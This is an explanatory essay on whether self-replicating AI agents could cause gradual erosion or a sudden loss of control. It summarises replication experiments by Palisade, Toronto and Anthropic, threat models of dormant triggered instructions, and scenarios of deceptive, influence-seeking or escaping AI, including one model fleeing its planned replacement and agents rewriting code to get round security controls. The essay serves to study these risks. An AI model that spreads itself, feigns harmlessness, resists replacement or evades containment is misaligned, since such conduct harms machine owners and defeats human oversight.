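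Segerie was far more pessimistic about agents that can fully adapt, hide and resist shutdown. He gave a 60 per cent chance that they would set off an irreversible process and a gradual loss of control. He argued that people could not switch off the internet without cutting off cities' food supply, and that a single surviving copy would be enough to start the spread again. Over time, selection would favour the copies best at preserving themselves, and he expected this to push them towards a full takeover eventually.

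A critic answered that such agents would exist at the fringes of society, constantly fighting off attempts to remove them. To remain dangerous, they would also have to improve as fast as the leading AI companies' models while using far less computing power. If they grew rich enough to buy more computing power, they would have to deceive the police and everyone they did business with. The critic granted that a superintelligence could do all this, but thought the threat from systems near human level was overrated.

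Segerie replied that an agent whose only goal was to copy itself would not have to beat its rivals, as long as it could cover its costs. This is a good answer to the claim that the agents would die out, but not to the claim that they would stay weak, because an agent can cover its costs for years without becoming a danger to a government. Another participant argued more narrowly that rogue agents of roughly human ability could survive a concerted effort to shut them down if they worked in dozens or hundreds of separate cells. He accepted that survival alone would not let them take over or do great damage.

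The agents might not need to do their own research, though. An agent made of text files can switch to a better model when one appears, and a weight-based replicator can download the next open-weight release. A population that had been a nuisance for two years could then become more capable within days. But defenders can use the same model, and usually a stronger commercial one too, so the upgrade helps the agents most against people who don't defend themselves.

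Competition may also hold the agents back. One commenter on *Personality Self-Replicators* suggested that clumsy replicators would drain the least protected cryptocurrency wallets and waste the money on computation, leaving less for a stronger successor. Agents that rely on the same model, the same free hosting or the same kind of victim would also interfere with one another.

People who expect gradual erosion can accept much of this, because their claim doesn't require a takeover. It would hold if small organisations could no longer trust their own systems, or if a hospital had to go back to paper for a week several times a year. Either outcome would require agents to spread from neglected devices into systems that people depend on. Bailey told Engadget that even misbehaving agents will struggle against hardened devices, and a bank that replaces its keys and patches promptly can stay secure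 even when a great many televisions are infected. A rural clinic with one part-time technician, a ten-year-old server and the same password on both its cameras is much more vulnerable.

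## The case that a slow build-up ends in a sudden break

Gradual erosion and sudden compromise could be two phases of one process. Weak agents would spread for months or years without much consequence, until some change let them do serious damage together.

Paul Christiano described a process like this in *What failure looks like* (2019). He was writing about AI systems that companies and governments deploy on purpose, but much of his reasoning also applies to agents that copy themselves onto strangers' machines. At the time, he expected a slow loss of control first and thought a single powerful AI was unlikely to take its makers by surprise.

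### Christiano's two phases

The slow phase arises because machine learning makes trial and error much more powerful, and trial and error works better for goals that people can measure quickly than for goals that are hard to measure. A police force that uses AI to reduce complaints may end up with a system that hides the force's failures and discourages people from complaining. Similarly, if a company judges its security software by the number of open alerts, the software can lower that number by fixing problems or by no longer reporting them. For a while, people notice such failures and choose better measures. As the systems grow more complicated, people need automation to find and correct the failures too, and there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

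The sudden phase comes from systems that seek influence, as corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth do. Training favours whatever scores well, and an influence-seeking system will score well as long as doing so leads people to rely on it more, so its developers can't easily tell it from a system that simply does what they want. Christiano didn't know how often training would produce such systems, though he found it very plausible that it would by default. He also saw some hope, because training changes a system little by little, and the system might learn to do roughly the right thing before it is sophisticated enough to fake it.

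Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* argues that influence-seeking systems would at first make themselves useful and look harmless, because people would switch off any that misbehaved. Once society depended on automation so heavily that it could not recover if many systems failed together, the influence-seeking ones would have more to gain from controlling what was left after a collapse than from continuing to cooperate. Christiano expected the break to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, since that is when recovery would first become impossible.

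Suppose a port relies on 100 automated systems. If three misbehave in a quiet week, staff switch them off and the other 97 keep the ships moving. But if the same three misbehave during a hurricane, the others are also operating in conditions unlike anything in their training, and 30 more fail, including some that the engineers need for repairs.

Christiano's systems each respond to the same change in circumstances, so they don't need a common plan, and none has to be strong enough to win alone. This differs from Bostrom's treacherous turn, in which a single AI waits until it is that strong.

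Christiano also worried that governments would not respond until they had seen a clear warning. If people are good at stopping small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one.

### Slow replicators as a warning

Slow replicators might provide such a warning. Zhou and Freeman call them a "bellwether" for faster ones. If a small model can spread across TV boxes, a larger model on better hardware can presumably spread faster. TechRadar reports that Anthropic thinks advanced replicators might eventually get through data centres' hardened defences.

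On the two-phase view, the slow population itself becomes dangerous. This is a stronger claim than calling it a bellwether, which is only a sign of what is coming. If the slow replicators are only a bellwether, the fast one could be a separate program with no connection to them, and then cleaning every TV box in the world would not prevent it.

The warning could also come too late. On ability alone, the fast kind of replicator is closer than the slow kind, because GLM-5.2 has already completed the replication sequence in simplified tests and small models have not. The slow kind may still appear first, because data centres are much better defended than televisions.

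### The Rogue Replication Timeline

Alvin Ånestrand's *Rogue Replication Timeline* (2025), a variant of the AI Futures Project's fictional forecast *AI 2027*, describes how a slowly growing population of rogue AIs might change. In the story, rogue AIs begin to spread in mid-2026, after somebody publishes the weights of a sufficiently capable model. By November about 100,000 are running. About 70 per cent of them mainly earn money, 20 per cent engage in cyberwarfare, and only 3 per cent have destructive goals. Governments can't remove them all without closing most data centres, so they concentrate on the most harmful. The less harmful ones continue to multiply, and some later turn destructive.

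In one scenario, China steals Agent-2, a much stronger model, from the leading American company in early 2027, and the US government responds by sending out copies of the model to conduct cyberattacks. Some of these copies rent computers from a cloud provider, where somebody notices what they are, extracts the weights and sells access to them. Within a month anyone with enough hardware can run Agent-2, and it quickly replaces most of the existing rogue AIs. The number of rogue AIs takes from November to April to grow tenfold, to about a million, but their abilities improve within weeks.

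The story's dates have not held up so far. In October 2026 Zhou and Freeman still thought small replicators were months away. A later model, not the early replicators, causes the story's final crisis. In Ånestrand's *What if Agent-4 breaks out*, this model escapes from its developer in October 2027 after discovering a plan to replace it with a safer one. The slow phase helps the defenders, because constant trouble from rogue AIs pushes governments to cooperate earlier. A long period of minor harm could therefore make a later break less likely, if people recognise the cause.

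### Compromise that lies dormant

The slow phase might involve no visible spread. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) considers a hidden instruction that sits in many AI agents and does nothing until a certain condition occurs. Matsuoka calls this the "Order 66" scenario, after the command in the Star Wars films that makes a trusted army, which had been altered in advance, turn against the people it had protected.

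In his invented example, a company uses the same agent on developers' laptops, in software testing and in managing its cloud accounts. A popular add-on or a shared memory record contains a dormant instruction to delete data. The agents work normally for months, until a routine-looking email triggers the instruction. The sender need not be the person who planted it. Agents that can only write text do no damage, but those with access to the company's files start deleting them. If the same accounts also control the backups, the company may be unable to restore what it has lost.

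Matsuoka identifies five conditions for this kind of destruction: a dormant instruction, something that activates it, an agent with enough authority to do harm, targets within its reach, and a failed recovery. The instruction can reach many agents if someone plants it before a product's release, if someone adds it later to the agents' memory or add-ons, or if agents pass it to one another. An attacker who can plant it in a widely used product therefore doesn't need a worm to spread it.

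Where agents do pass an infection on, Matsuoka shows that it can persist even if no single kind of agent could sustain it. Suppose each infected email or coding agent infects, on average, 0.6 other agents of its own kind and 0.5 of the other kind. The infection would die out in either group alone, but with both groups together, each infected agent produces an average of 1.1 new infections. In Matsuoka's own example, which is also hypothetical, the equivalent figure is 1.092. Isolating the agents and limiting what persists in them reduces it to 0.381.

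Researchers have demonstrated the separate parts of the scenario, often with high success rates. But Matsuoka found no public case up to 5 August 2026 in which an attack completed the whole sequence. He warns against treating separate experiments as evidence for the complete attack, since a success rate from one set-up may not carry over to another. His analysis shows that sudden, correlated damage is technically credible, but he declines to predict it.

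### What could turn slow into fast

An existing population has a head start because its copies are already in place. Suppose 100,000 copies run on TV boxes and cameras, and a few hundred share a home network with a work laptop. The copies cannot break into an up-to-date laptop. Then a developer publishes a model that can, the copies download it, and within a week they have tried every laptop they can reach. Some attempts succeed and give the copies access to employers' systems, although the number of infected TV boxes has hardly changed.

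For this to happen, the new model must also fit on the devices, unless the copies are API-based and can pay for access to it.

Agents could also get round the size limit if a few copies reached data-centre hardware and ran a large model there to direct all the others. Anthropic's replication test worked roughly this way, according to Tom's Hardware, with GLM-5.2 running on a separate server and directing the work on eight emulated devices. Such a population could improve very quickly, but only until defenders disconnected the servers.

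A newly discovered flaw in widely used software could also speed up the spread. When a manufacturer announces a flaw in one of its routers, an attacker starting from nothing must first find the affected routers. Copies that have spent a year in people's homes may already have identified the router they are connected to. They could all attack at once, before most households had installed the update.

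Finally, the copies could all act at once on a common signal, such as a date or a message. The signal would give them no new abilities, but the simultaneous damage could overwhelm the people who have to repair it. For example, hospital technicians who could rebuild one server a week for a year couldn't rebuild all 52 in one night.

### Two human precedents

People have already prepared attacks this patiently. In October 2021 somebody using the name Jia Tan began contributing to XZ Utils, a free compression program that most versions of Linux include. Over the next two years Jia Tan did useful work, gained the maintainer's trust and got permission to publish new versions. The version released on 24 February 2024 contained a backdoor that could have let its owner run commands on a great many servers.

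Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, disclosed the backdoor on 29 March 2024, after investigating why logins on a test machine took about half a second too long. This was 34 days after the first compromised release and almost two and a half years after Jia Tan's first contribution. The backdoor had reached test versions of several Linux systems but not the stable versions that most servers run. Jia Tan's two years of helpful work closely resemble the early behaviour that Christiano expected from influence-seeking AI.

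In February 2024, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners reported that Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the US government links to the Chinese state, had been inside some victims' networks for at least five years. The victims included energy, water, transport and communications organisations. Microsoft had publicly identified the group in May 2023. China denies involvement. The security firm Dragos later reported that the group had access to a small electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, for more than 300 days before the FBI alerted the utility in November 2023.

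Volt Typhoon hid its activity by sending traffic through hundreds of old home and small-office routers, many of which no longer received updates. These neglected, seemingly unimportant devices helped the group stay inside critical systems.

Both cases show that a quiet phase can last for years, but neither reached the destructive phase. In both, people were in charge and could keep to their purpose throughout. A population of error-prone agents may not be able to keep to a purpose for that long.

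### Decay, leaks and failed coordination

Attackers lose hidden access as owners replace and clean their machines. If owners clean or replace 5 per cent of the infected machines each month and the copies stop spreading, only about 29 per cent remain infected after two years. Ordinary maintenance can also remove an attacker's way in by accident. Developers of another Linux component were already making a change that would have blocked the XZ backdoor, and some observers suspect that this made Jia Tan hurry. Volt Typhoon returned to the same victims over several years to check and renew its access. Agents could do the same, but each visit would give defenders another chance to notice them.

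A larger population is also harder to hide. Suppose each copy has a 1 in 100,000 chance per day of being found by someone who recognises it. A single copy would probably go unnoticed for as long as its machine lasted, but with 100,000 copies, somebody would find about one a day. Each discovery would give investigators files and traffic patterns to look for elsewhere. Volt Typhoon stayed hidden partly because it chose relatively few targets and mostly used tools already on their systems, whereas an agent that copies its own weights has to move gigabytes of data.

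This objection is weaker where nobody acts on what they find. A population of agents on TV boxes can persist without hiding if the owners never clean the devices, as long as people believe it will stay harmless.

Coordination may be the hardest part for self-propagating agents. Copies alter their own files and run on different models, so they may respond differently to the same signal or miss it. A dormant instruction is also useless to a copy until the signal comes, so selection does not preserve it. If each new copy has a 1 per cent chance of losing the instruction, about 40 per cent of copies will lack it after 50 generations. The remaining 60 per cent could still do a lot of damage.

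Christiano's account avoids part of this problem because it needs no signal, but his systems must still recognise at about the same time that recovery has become impossible. If some misjudge this, their failures could provide the medium-sized warning he feared people would never get.

### Telling a build-up from pure erosion

Bailey expects self-replicating models to appear, but told Engadget it is "a completely open question" whether they will have the consequences Anthropic describes. For a long time, a build-up to a sudden break would look much the same as pure erosion, with more infected devices each month and little visible harm.

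Pure erosion and a build-up should differ in how the copies use valuable access. Under pure erosion, the most successful copies are those that spread and cover their own costs, so a copy that obtained a water company's administrator password would probably use it or sell it soon. If investigators found many such passwords that agents had kept valid for months but never used, a build-up would be the better explanation. US officials used similar reasoning when they concluded that Volt Typhoon was preparing to disrupt its targets, since many of them had little value for spying.

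The release of a stronger small model would provide another test. If security is only eroding, losses should keep rising fairly steadily, mostly on badly maintained systems. In a build-up, machines infected for months would start breaking into well-defended systems within days of the release. Researchers could look for this in advance by giving a captured agent a stronger model on an isolated network and seeing whether it only copies itself more reliably or begins attacking systems it had previously left alone.

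## The case that human attackers, not runaway agents, are the main risk

Many security specialists accept that AI agents can break into computers, but expect most of the damage to come from criminals and governments using them. Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, took this position after Palisade's replication experiment. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, he says self-replication is probably less urgent, for now, than ransomware, stolen logins and ordinary software flaws. He worries more about "threat actors using agentic AI to accelerate familiar attack chains".

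This view doesn't require believing that rogue agents are impossible. After three months of revelations about rogue AI, Jessica Ji, a senior research analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thought it sensible to consider AI spreading by itself. But she took Zhou and Freeman's work as a hypothetical rather than a prediction, because nobody yet knows how likely such an event is, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Anthropic warns AI models may soon self-replicate*. "It's not zero, but nor is it guaranteed," she said. The likelihood could turn out to be high, but criminals already attack every day and are certain to use better tools.

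### Slow models and scarce hardware

Palisade's agent had to copy about 119 gigabytes of weights to each new machine. Over a connection of 100 megabits a second, each copy would take more than two and a half hours and generate conspicuous traffic. Watkins thinks a model as powerful as Mythos, one of Anthropic's strongest, cannot currently replicate itself because it needs too much computing power.

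Small models are easier to move but very slow on cheap devices. Anthropic estimated that, at the speed of its TV boxes, a model with 9 billion parameters would take 28 to 51 hours to set up inference on a new host, and one with 26 billion would take 71 to 150 hours. A conventional worm can reach tens of thousands of machines in minutes. Tom's Hardware calculated that infecting two million devices would take agents around 6,300 years of combined work, even with the shortest of these setup times.

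That last figure is a little misleading because the copies would work in parallel. If every copy set up another in 28 hours, and none failed or disappeared, one copy would become two million in 21 doublings, or about 25 days. Real agents fail often and would take much longer, but slowness alone doesn't rule them out as a threat.

The hardware is a bigger problem. Anthropic considered a fleet about the size of the Kimwolf botnet at its peak, with more than two million devices. If every 15 devices shared one copy of the 26-billion-parameter model, the fleet could run about 133,000 copies, with a combined output equal to roughly 40 H100s, a type of data-centre GPU. If H100s rent for $2 an hour each, a criminal could get the same output for about $58,000 a month without infecting any devices.

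Anthropic replies that a real replicator could also take over better hardware and wouldn't need to put a model on every machine. Tom's Hardware objects that devices sharing a split model would still exchange a lot of traffic and so be easy to detect. This is true on monitored networks, but few households monitor their televisions' traffic.

An agent can avoid the problem of size altogether by running on stolen accounts, as long as the provider does not block them.

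It is easier for human attackers to keep the model on their own servers and put only a small program on the victim's network to report back and carry out instructions. An attacker who already has servers and money therefore has much less need for an agent that carries its own model.

### Networks built to be broken into

Live Science points out that Palisade's researchers told the models to replicate, gave them the tools and directed them at systems full of deliberate flaws. Anthropic's test network was easier still, since its emulated devices had a debugging port open with no password. GLM-5.2 installed a much smaller model on each device instead of copying itself. Ravid Shwartz Ziv, an AI researcher at Meta, called this interesting engineering but not yet evidence of AI worms spreading in the real world, according to Townhall's *Anthropic Says AI Models May Soon Replicate Across Household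 Devices* (2026).

Michael Bailey, a botnet researcher at Georgia Tech, told Engadget that even the word "self-replicating" was "somewhat of a misnomer". A worm installs a full copy of itself on each machine, whereas Anthropic's TV boxes each held part of one model. He added that worms can already change their signature and behaviour, while an AI botnet would have to retrain its models to do the same. Retraining is probably unnecessary, because an agent can rewrite its notes, instructions and the programs it uses without changing any weights.

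Real networks also differ from laboratories in ways that are hard to reproduce. The University of Toronto's worm spread through most of an isolated test network in a week. Responding to that result in TechTarget's *Researchers build autonomous AI worm that can reason and adapt*, Trevor Horwitz, head of security at TrustNet, said that company networks are "messy", with old systems, inconsistent settings and security tools that obstruct intruders. But mess can also help an attacker. Mike Wilkes, head of security at Aikido Security, noted that large companies tend to have forgotten devices and exceptions to their own rules, and that an AI worm could spread using only known flaws and weak passwords.

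Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) took a similar view to Horwitz's in December 2025. Models' success rates on its self-replication tests had risen from under 5 per cent to over 60 per cent in two years, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. But AISI judged that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, partly because they struggled to gain and keep access to new computing resources. It also had no evidence that models tried to replicate spontaneously. The break-in at Hugging Face seven months later weakened the broader assumption that agents attack only what people tell them to attack, though it did not involve this kind of replication.

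### Who does the work

Bailey's main argument is that AI will "redistribute" the work of building botnets. He expects software to do what programmers used to do, while the botnets themselves remain much the same.

Suppose a criminal uses an AI model to adapt a worm to a rare brand of camera overnight for $20, a job that would take a programmer a week. The worm can still be a small conventional program with no AI in it, so it spreads at its usual speed.

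Horwitz expects attackers to use AI in this piecemeal way, to study targets, choose flaws, write phishing messages and exploit stolen logins. Tim Mitchell, a researcher at the security firm Sophos, made a similar point about the Chinese-linked espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025. In his view, the hackers used existing tools but had an AI agent run them instead of a person. He said in TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* that defenders therefore faced nothing new but had much less time to notice the attack.

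Speeding up a known attack can matter as much as inventing a new one. Ransomware gangs take about four days, on average, to go from first access to locking a victim's files. A security team that needs two days to respond can stop them, but it would be too late if an agent completed the same steps in one day.

Bailey is also confident that familiar defences will work, and recommends patching, isolating devices from one another and using good passwords. Horwitz adds that AI-powered threats do not make such controls obsolete. But many people have ignored this advice for decades. Developers can't easily solve the problem by building safeguards into open-weight models either. Chris Canal's company EquiStamp, working with the non-profit FAR.AI, found that practically any method people can find on Google will remove those safeguards, and criminals can use these methods today.

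### Whether the laboratories exaggerate

Ciaran Martin, who accused Anthropic of "vendor exaggeration", had some reason for suspicion. The company clearly stood to gain commercially from attention, since it filed to go public soon after publishing the research. It had faced a similar charge in November 2025 over the espionage campaign. Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group refused to believe that the hackers could get so much more out of Claude than other customers could, and TechRadar noted that few of the attempted break-ins had succeeded.

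Canal thinks it more likely that AI companies are worried about one another's recklessness, because each knows its rivals are under the same pressure to release models quickly. Anthropic also published the facts that its critics use against it, including its statement, reported by The Korea Times, that the experiments did not demonstrate replication through commercial data centres.

The critics have interests of their own. Shwartz Ziv works for a competitor, but Horwitz and Wilkes work for security companies that would presumably gain from alarm, which makes their calm more persuasive. Wilkes even advised against buying products sold as defences against AI malware.

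Anthropic's motives are a reason to read its forecasts carefully, but a company can exaggerate a danger that is real. Palisade and the Toronto researchers, working without Anthropic, reached broadly similar results about what agents can do.

### The main course and the surprises

The most detailed version of this view is in a March 2026 report on what it calls highly autonomous cyber-capable agents, or HACCAs. A HACCA can run an entire hacking operation without supervision, at least as well as ten experienced hackers could with several months and up to $1 million. The report predicts that people will direct most of these agents.

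Its main forecast is that states will be the first to have HACCAs. An early HACCA might cost tens of millions of dollars and need expert hackers as well as the best AI models, which would probably limit it to the United States and China. Both would have a strong reason to want one, because an intelligence agency that wants to stay inside an enemy's network for months needs skilled people to keep renewing its access and judge when to act. If agents did this work, the agency could stay inside many more networks at once and would lose less when somebody discovered it in one of them.

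Costs would then fall, and within perhaps one to three years other states and criminal groups would begin to get similar agents. A mid-level gang might gain skills that only elite government hackers once had. According to the report, the greatest concern is organisations such as small utilities and hospitals, which have struggled to adopt even current security practices. The report also includes the possibility that the great powers never build a full HACCA, because they might find early ones unreliable or prefer separate tools, such as automated reconnaissance, that are easier to control.

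Loss of control is one of two "strategic surprises" in the report, alongside a cyberattack that accidentally sets off a nuclear crisis. A state could lose control of a HACCA because the agent pursued the wrong goals, an enemy hijacked it or several agents interacted in unforeseen ways. According to the report, this is unlikely with early HACCAs. A gang can supply its agent with servers, money and repairs. A rogue agent would have to provide all of these itself, keep its copies working together and stick to its objectives, while its former owner and everyone else tried to shut it down.

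The report tentatively concludes that rogue agents would reach highly destructive abilities before anyone else only under certain conditions. One critical factor is whether the leading companies slow down or pause. Dario Amodei has since asked them to slow down, which could help rogue agents get ahead, but only if the agents had some way to keep improving in the meantime.

The report recommends that governments prepare for loss of control anyway, because the results could be catastrophic and the change to a self-sustaining population of agents might be hard to foresee. "Main risk" can mean either the most likely harm or the one with the greatest expected damage. If loss of control were 50 times less likely than a serious criminal campaign but did 100 times the damage, its expected damage would be twice as large. Nobody has reliable figures for these likelihoods or damages, so the sceptics'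 case is considerably stronger about which harm will probably happen first than about which matters most.

### When HACCAs might arrive

The report bases its estimate of 2028 to 2030 on what it calls a naive extrapolation. It assumes that a HACCA must succeed half the time on tasks that would take a human expert a month, or about 192 working hours. In METR's software engineering tests, GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, succeeded half the time on tasks that take humans 6 hours 34 minutes. Reaching 192 hours would take 4.9 doublings, or until late 2028 at METR's rate of one every seven months. The later date is based on AISI's cybersecurity tests, in which models managed tasks of 1 hour 20 minutes in about mid-2025. Reaching 192 hours from there would take 7.2 doublings, or until the second quarter of 2030 at eight months each.

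Small changes in the assumptions shift these dates a lot. At an 80 per cent success rate, GPT-5.2 managed tasks of only 55 minutes, and the same calculation gives mid-2030 instead of late 2028. An agent that has only one chance to get past a guarded system may well need the higher rate, while one that can easily try again may not.

Later measurements point to earlier dates. AISI estimated in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) that METR's 80 per cent measure doubles every 4.2 months. If the 50 per cent measure grows equally fast, the software estimate moves from late 2028 to about the third quarter of 2027. At the same rate, the cybersecurity estimate would move from 2030 to around the end of 2027. But METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that its current tasks cannot reliably measure anything above 16 hours, so nobody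 can yet check whether the trend holds between 16 and 192 hours.

Neither set of tests covers every ability a HACCA would need. Both leave out coordination between many agents, for example, and the swarm that broke into Hugging Face suggests that this ability is arriving early. They also leave out avoiding detection for months, but there is much less evidence that agents can do this.

These dates don't conflict with Zhou and Freeman's forecast for the end of 2026, because a program that spreads between TV boxes using factory passwords needs far less ability than one that does the work of ten experienced hackers.

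### Fast and slow campaigns under human direction

Even if people control the agents, the damage could be gradual or sudden. A gang that rents out its botnet wants the infected devices to keep working quietly for years. Spies also want long-term hidden access, as Volt Typhoon's long stay in American networks showed. A state at war might prefer what the HACCA report calls a "digital blitz", in which agents enter many organisations beforehand by combining minor flaws, then erase data at all of them at once. Such an attack would not need a single rare flaw like the one that let WannaCry spread.

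People who start such a campaign may not be able to limit it. Stuxnet, a worm aimed at Iran's nuclear facilities, spread to computers in several other countries. NotPetya, which Russia created, also hit the Russian oil company Rosneft. Both spread further than the people behind them intended, even though neither program could choose its own targets or change its plan.

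## What laboratory experiments show about AI agents copying themselves

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai tested whether a language model could start a running copy of itself on a computer it was already allowed to use. By mid-2026, other groups were releasing agents into small networks and counting how many machines the agents took over. People on all sides of the argument cite these results, but the success rates are hard to compare across experiments because each group made different steps easy in order to study the rest.

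### Early tests of copying

The Fudan researchers used two open-weight models that were weaker than the best models at the time. A Llama model from Meta produced a running copy in 50 per cent of trials and a Qwen model from Alibaba in 90 per cent, according to *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, a commentary on the study. In March 2025 the group reported that 11 of 32 AI systems could copy themselves, including some with models small enough to fit on a personal computer.

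The commentary found gaps in the first study's statistics, but the task is the bigger limitation. The copy only had to run on a separate filesystem. The model didn't have to find another machine, break into it or stop anyone from deleting the copy. The studies show that fairly weak models could already copy themselves once somebody gave them access.

In 2025, Black and colleagues covered more of the process by testing its parts separately. Their benchmark, RepliBench, has 86 tasks in 20 families. They tested five leading models on it in an isolated environment, simulating outside services such as payment processors where they could. They concluded that the models were not yet a credible threat but were improving quickly.

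According to a later summary by Palisade Research, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50 per cent on 15 of the 20 task families, but a task counted as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded. A model that succeeds in only 7 per cent of single attempts would reach 50 per cent on this measure. An agent may well get ten attempts at breaking into a neglected camera, but a bank may lock it out after two.

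*SOCK* (2025), another set of replication tests, reported significant obstacles to persistent replication. Models had trouble retaining earlier information during long tasks, and groups of agents had trouble making decisions. The 2026 experimenters got around these problems partly with better models and partly with better software around them.

### Breaking in and copying the model

Palisade's researchers believe their experiment, published in May 2026, was the first in which an AI agent both broke into a computer and made a full copy of its own model. The agent ran on one virtual computer, and a second ran a web application with one easily exploited flaw and no other defences. The agent received one prompt for the whole attack, and the researchers counted an attempt as successful only if the new copy answered requests.

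Among the open-weight models, Qwen3.6-27B, with 27 billion parameters, succeeded in 16 of 48 attempts. A previous-generation model more than four times its size succeeded in 9 of 47. Two models with 35 billion parameters, also a generation apart, succeeded in 0 of 25 and 4 of 31.

The largest of these models, which has 122 billion parameters, had more trouble with copying than with hacking. It gained full control of the target in 64 per cent of attempts, but the second agent it started to do the copying got as far as finding the model files in only 26 per cent.

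These rates exclude runs in which the model refused. The 122-billion-parameter model refused in 77 of its 124 runs, so it made a working copy in about 7 per cent of all runs, compared with 19 per cent of those in which it tried. A criminal would probably remove the refusals first, so 19 per cent is the better guide to how often an agent directed by a criminal would succeed.

Anthropic's models improved fastest. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 2 of 36 attempts, or 6 per cent. Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 29 of 36, or 81 per cent. Samples this small leave a wide margin of error, but the likely ranges (roughly 2 to 18 per cent and 65 to 90 per cent) don't overlap. OpenAI's models went from 0 of 47 attempts to 12 of 36 between August 2025 and March 2026.

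However, neither company's models could copy themselves, because their weights stay on guarded servers. In these runs the models installed the 122-billion-parameter Qwen model instead. The 81 per cent figure therefore applies only to the first machine in a chain, since the next attack would come from the Qwen copy, which is much less reliable.

Palisade also tested how often such copies could copy themselves again. After a Qwen model had copied itself, the researchers saved the state of the new machine, restarted the agent from there against a target with a different flaw, and repeated the process. The copies succeeded in 9 per cent of attempts at the second machine and 6 per cent at the third. If each copy had only one try, a full chain of three would succeed about once in a thousand attempts, but copies that could keep trying would do far better.

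In the most realistic test, the researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B one prompt on a rented machine in Canada, and the model spread through machines in the United States, Finland and India without human help. Breaking into the three machines and installing itself on them took 2 hours 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes per machine. The researchers then ended the test. If every copy kept up that pace, never failed and never ran out of targets, one copy would become about 11,000 in 12 hours.

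The test conditions favoured the agents, because all three targets had data-centre GPUs and a flaw that was easy to exploit, and the researchers had arranged in advance which machine each copy would find next. One completed chain also isn't enough to estimate how often chains would fail.

In some of Palisade's other runs, the agent downloaded the model from Hugging Face instead of copying it from the attacking machine, although nobody had suggested it. Defenders watching only for large transfers between neighbouring machines would have missed the download.

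### A worm in a network of 33 machines

Palisade's agents attacked the target machine that the researchers gave them. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes the University of Toronto worm, which had a whole network to explore. The network's 33 virtual machines imitated a company's servers, workstations and smart devices and ran many versions of Linux and Windows. The worm started on one machine with no map of the network or list of its security flaws. It used an unmodified open-weight model from 2025 for its reasoning, which fits on one data-centre GPU.

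The researchers ran the worm 15 times, for seven days each. On average it gained administrator control of 23.1 machines, or 70 per cent of the network, and started working copies of itself on 20.4. (The paper gives 73.8 per cent instead of 70, apparently as a share of the 31.3 flaws that the worm identified.) The copying continued for about five generations on average and seven at most.

The worm correctly identified the flaw in 82 per cent of its attempts and gained control in 44 per cent. Once it had control, it installed a working copy 88 per cent of the time. In two thirds of the failed break-ins, it had chosen a suitable approach but written faulty code. Guan and colleagues expect better models to make fewer of these mistakes.

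The worm made up for many failures by trying again, since a machine that resisted one copy could be attacked later by another. But some machines must have been much harder for it to take than others. If every attempt had an independent 44 per cent chance of success, five attempts on each machine would have taken about 94 per cent of them, yet after a week the worm had still failed to take almost a third.

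Human-written software did much of the work. It stored what each copy learned, shared stolen passwords among the copies, and stopped the model from repeating failed approaches. The model also made so many errors when installing copies that the researchers wrote tools to handle most of that step, and the 88 per cent success rate depends on these tools. These tools probably explain why copying was easier than breaking in for the Toronto worm but harder for Palisade's largest Qwen model. An attacker would need to build similar software, but only once.

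Guan and colleagues also tested the worm on three additional machines with flaws disclosed in April and May 2026, too late for the model to have learned about them in training. They gave the worm access to published information about the flaws, and it gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. An agent can therefore exploit a new flaw soon after its disclosure, which weakens the hope that one patch would end an outbreak. The test doesn't show that the worm could discover unpublished flaws.

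In the main runs, the worm's model ran on a shared pool of GPUs because the laboratory did not have enough to equip every simulated network. In a separate test with real GPUs attached to the target machines, the worm set up the model and started a copy in 22 of 32 attempts. This showed that it could take over computing power, but Guan and colleagues acknowledge that the worm may have spread faster in the main runs than it could have if it had started with a single GPU.

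Even with this help, the number of copies at first rose at a roughly constant rate, then slowed as the worm ran out of easy targets. These runs provide no direct evidence of exponential growth, though a network of 33 machines may be too small to show it.

The agent sometimes rewrote its own code after a failed attempt, in some cases to get around security controls on the machine it occupied. The researchers therefore enforced containment from outside the virtual machines, where the agent could not interfere. They also counted infections by inspecting the machines independently rather than relying on the agent's logs. Defenders of real networks would have the same reason to distrust records kept on an infected machine.

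The researchers planted at least one flaw in every machine, and the network had no antivirus software, active firewall or security team. They deliberately left out features that would have helped the worm hide or survive removal. The worm is designed so that surviving copies can retake a cleaned machine, but this is untested because nobody cleaned any machines during the runs.

### Household devices

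Zhou and Freeman tested the parts of the process separately. Qwen3.5-9B got a model running on eight of the nine types of hardware they tried. According to Tom's Hardware, these ranged from small Jetson Nano boards and Macs to AI processors from Google and AMD.

Infobae's *Gusanos de IA que viven en electrodomésticos* (2026) reports that notes passed from one instance to the next raised the model's success rate from 45 per cent in the first generation to between 61 and 84 per cent in later ones. That reduces the average number of attempts per success from 2.2 to between 1.2 and 1.6.

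The notes helped the small model, but letting it query a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, for advice did not improve its results, because it could not formulate useful questions. Both findings concern setting up a model, and it is unclear whether notes would also help agents break into devices or avoid removal.

In the TV box test, Zhou and Freeman split Google's Gemma 4, which has 26 billion parameters, across 15 unbranded boxes that cost about $55 each. Each box did a small part of the calculation and passed its result on. Together they produced 0.39 tokens a second. Tom's Hardware points out that these boxes shared a fast local connection, so boxes in different homes would be even slower.

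In the replication test, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu, reached all eight emulated devices in four of five trials and seven in the fifth. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, and it installed a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on each device. No other open-weight model completed the sequence without direction from GLM-5.2.

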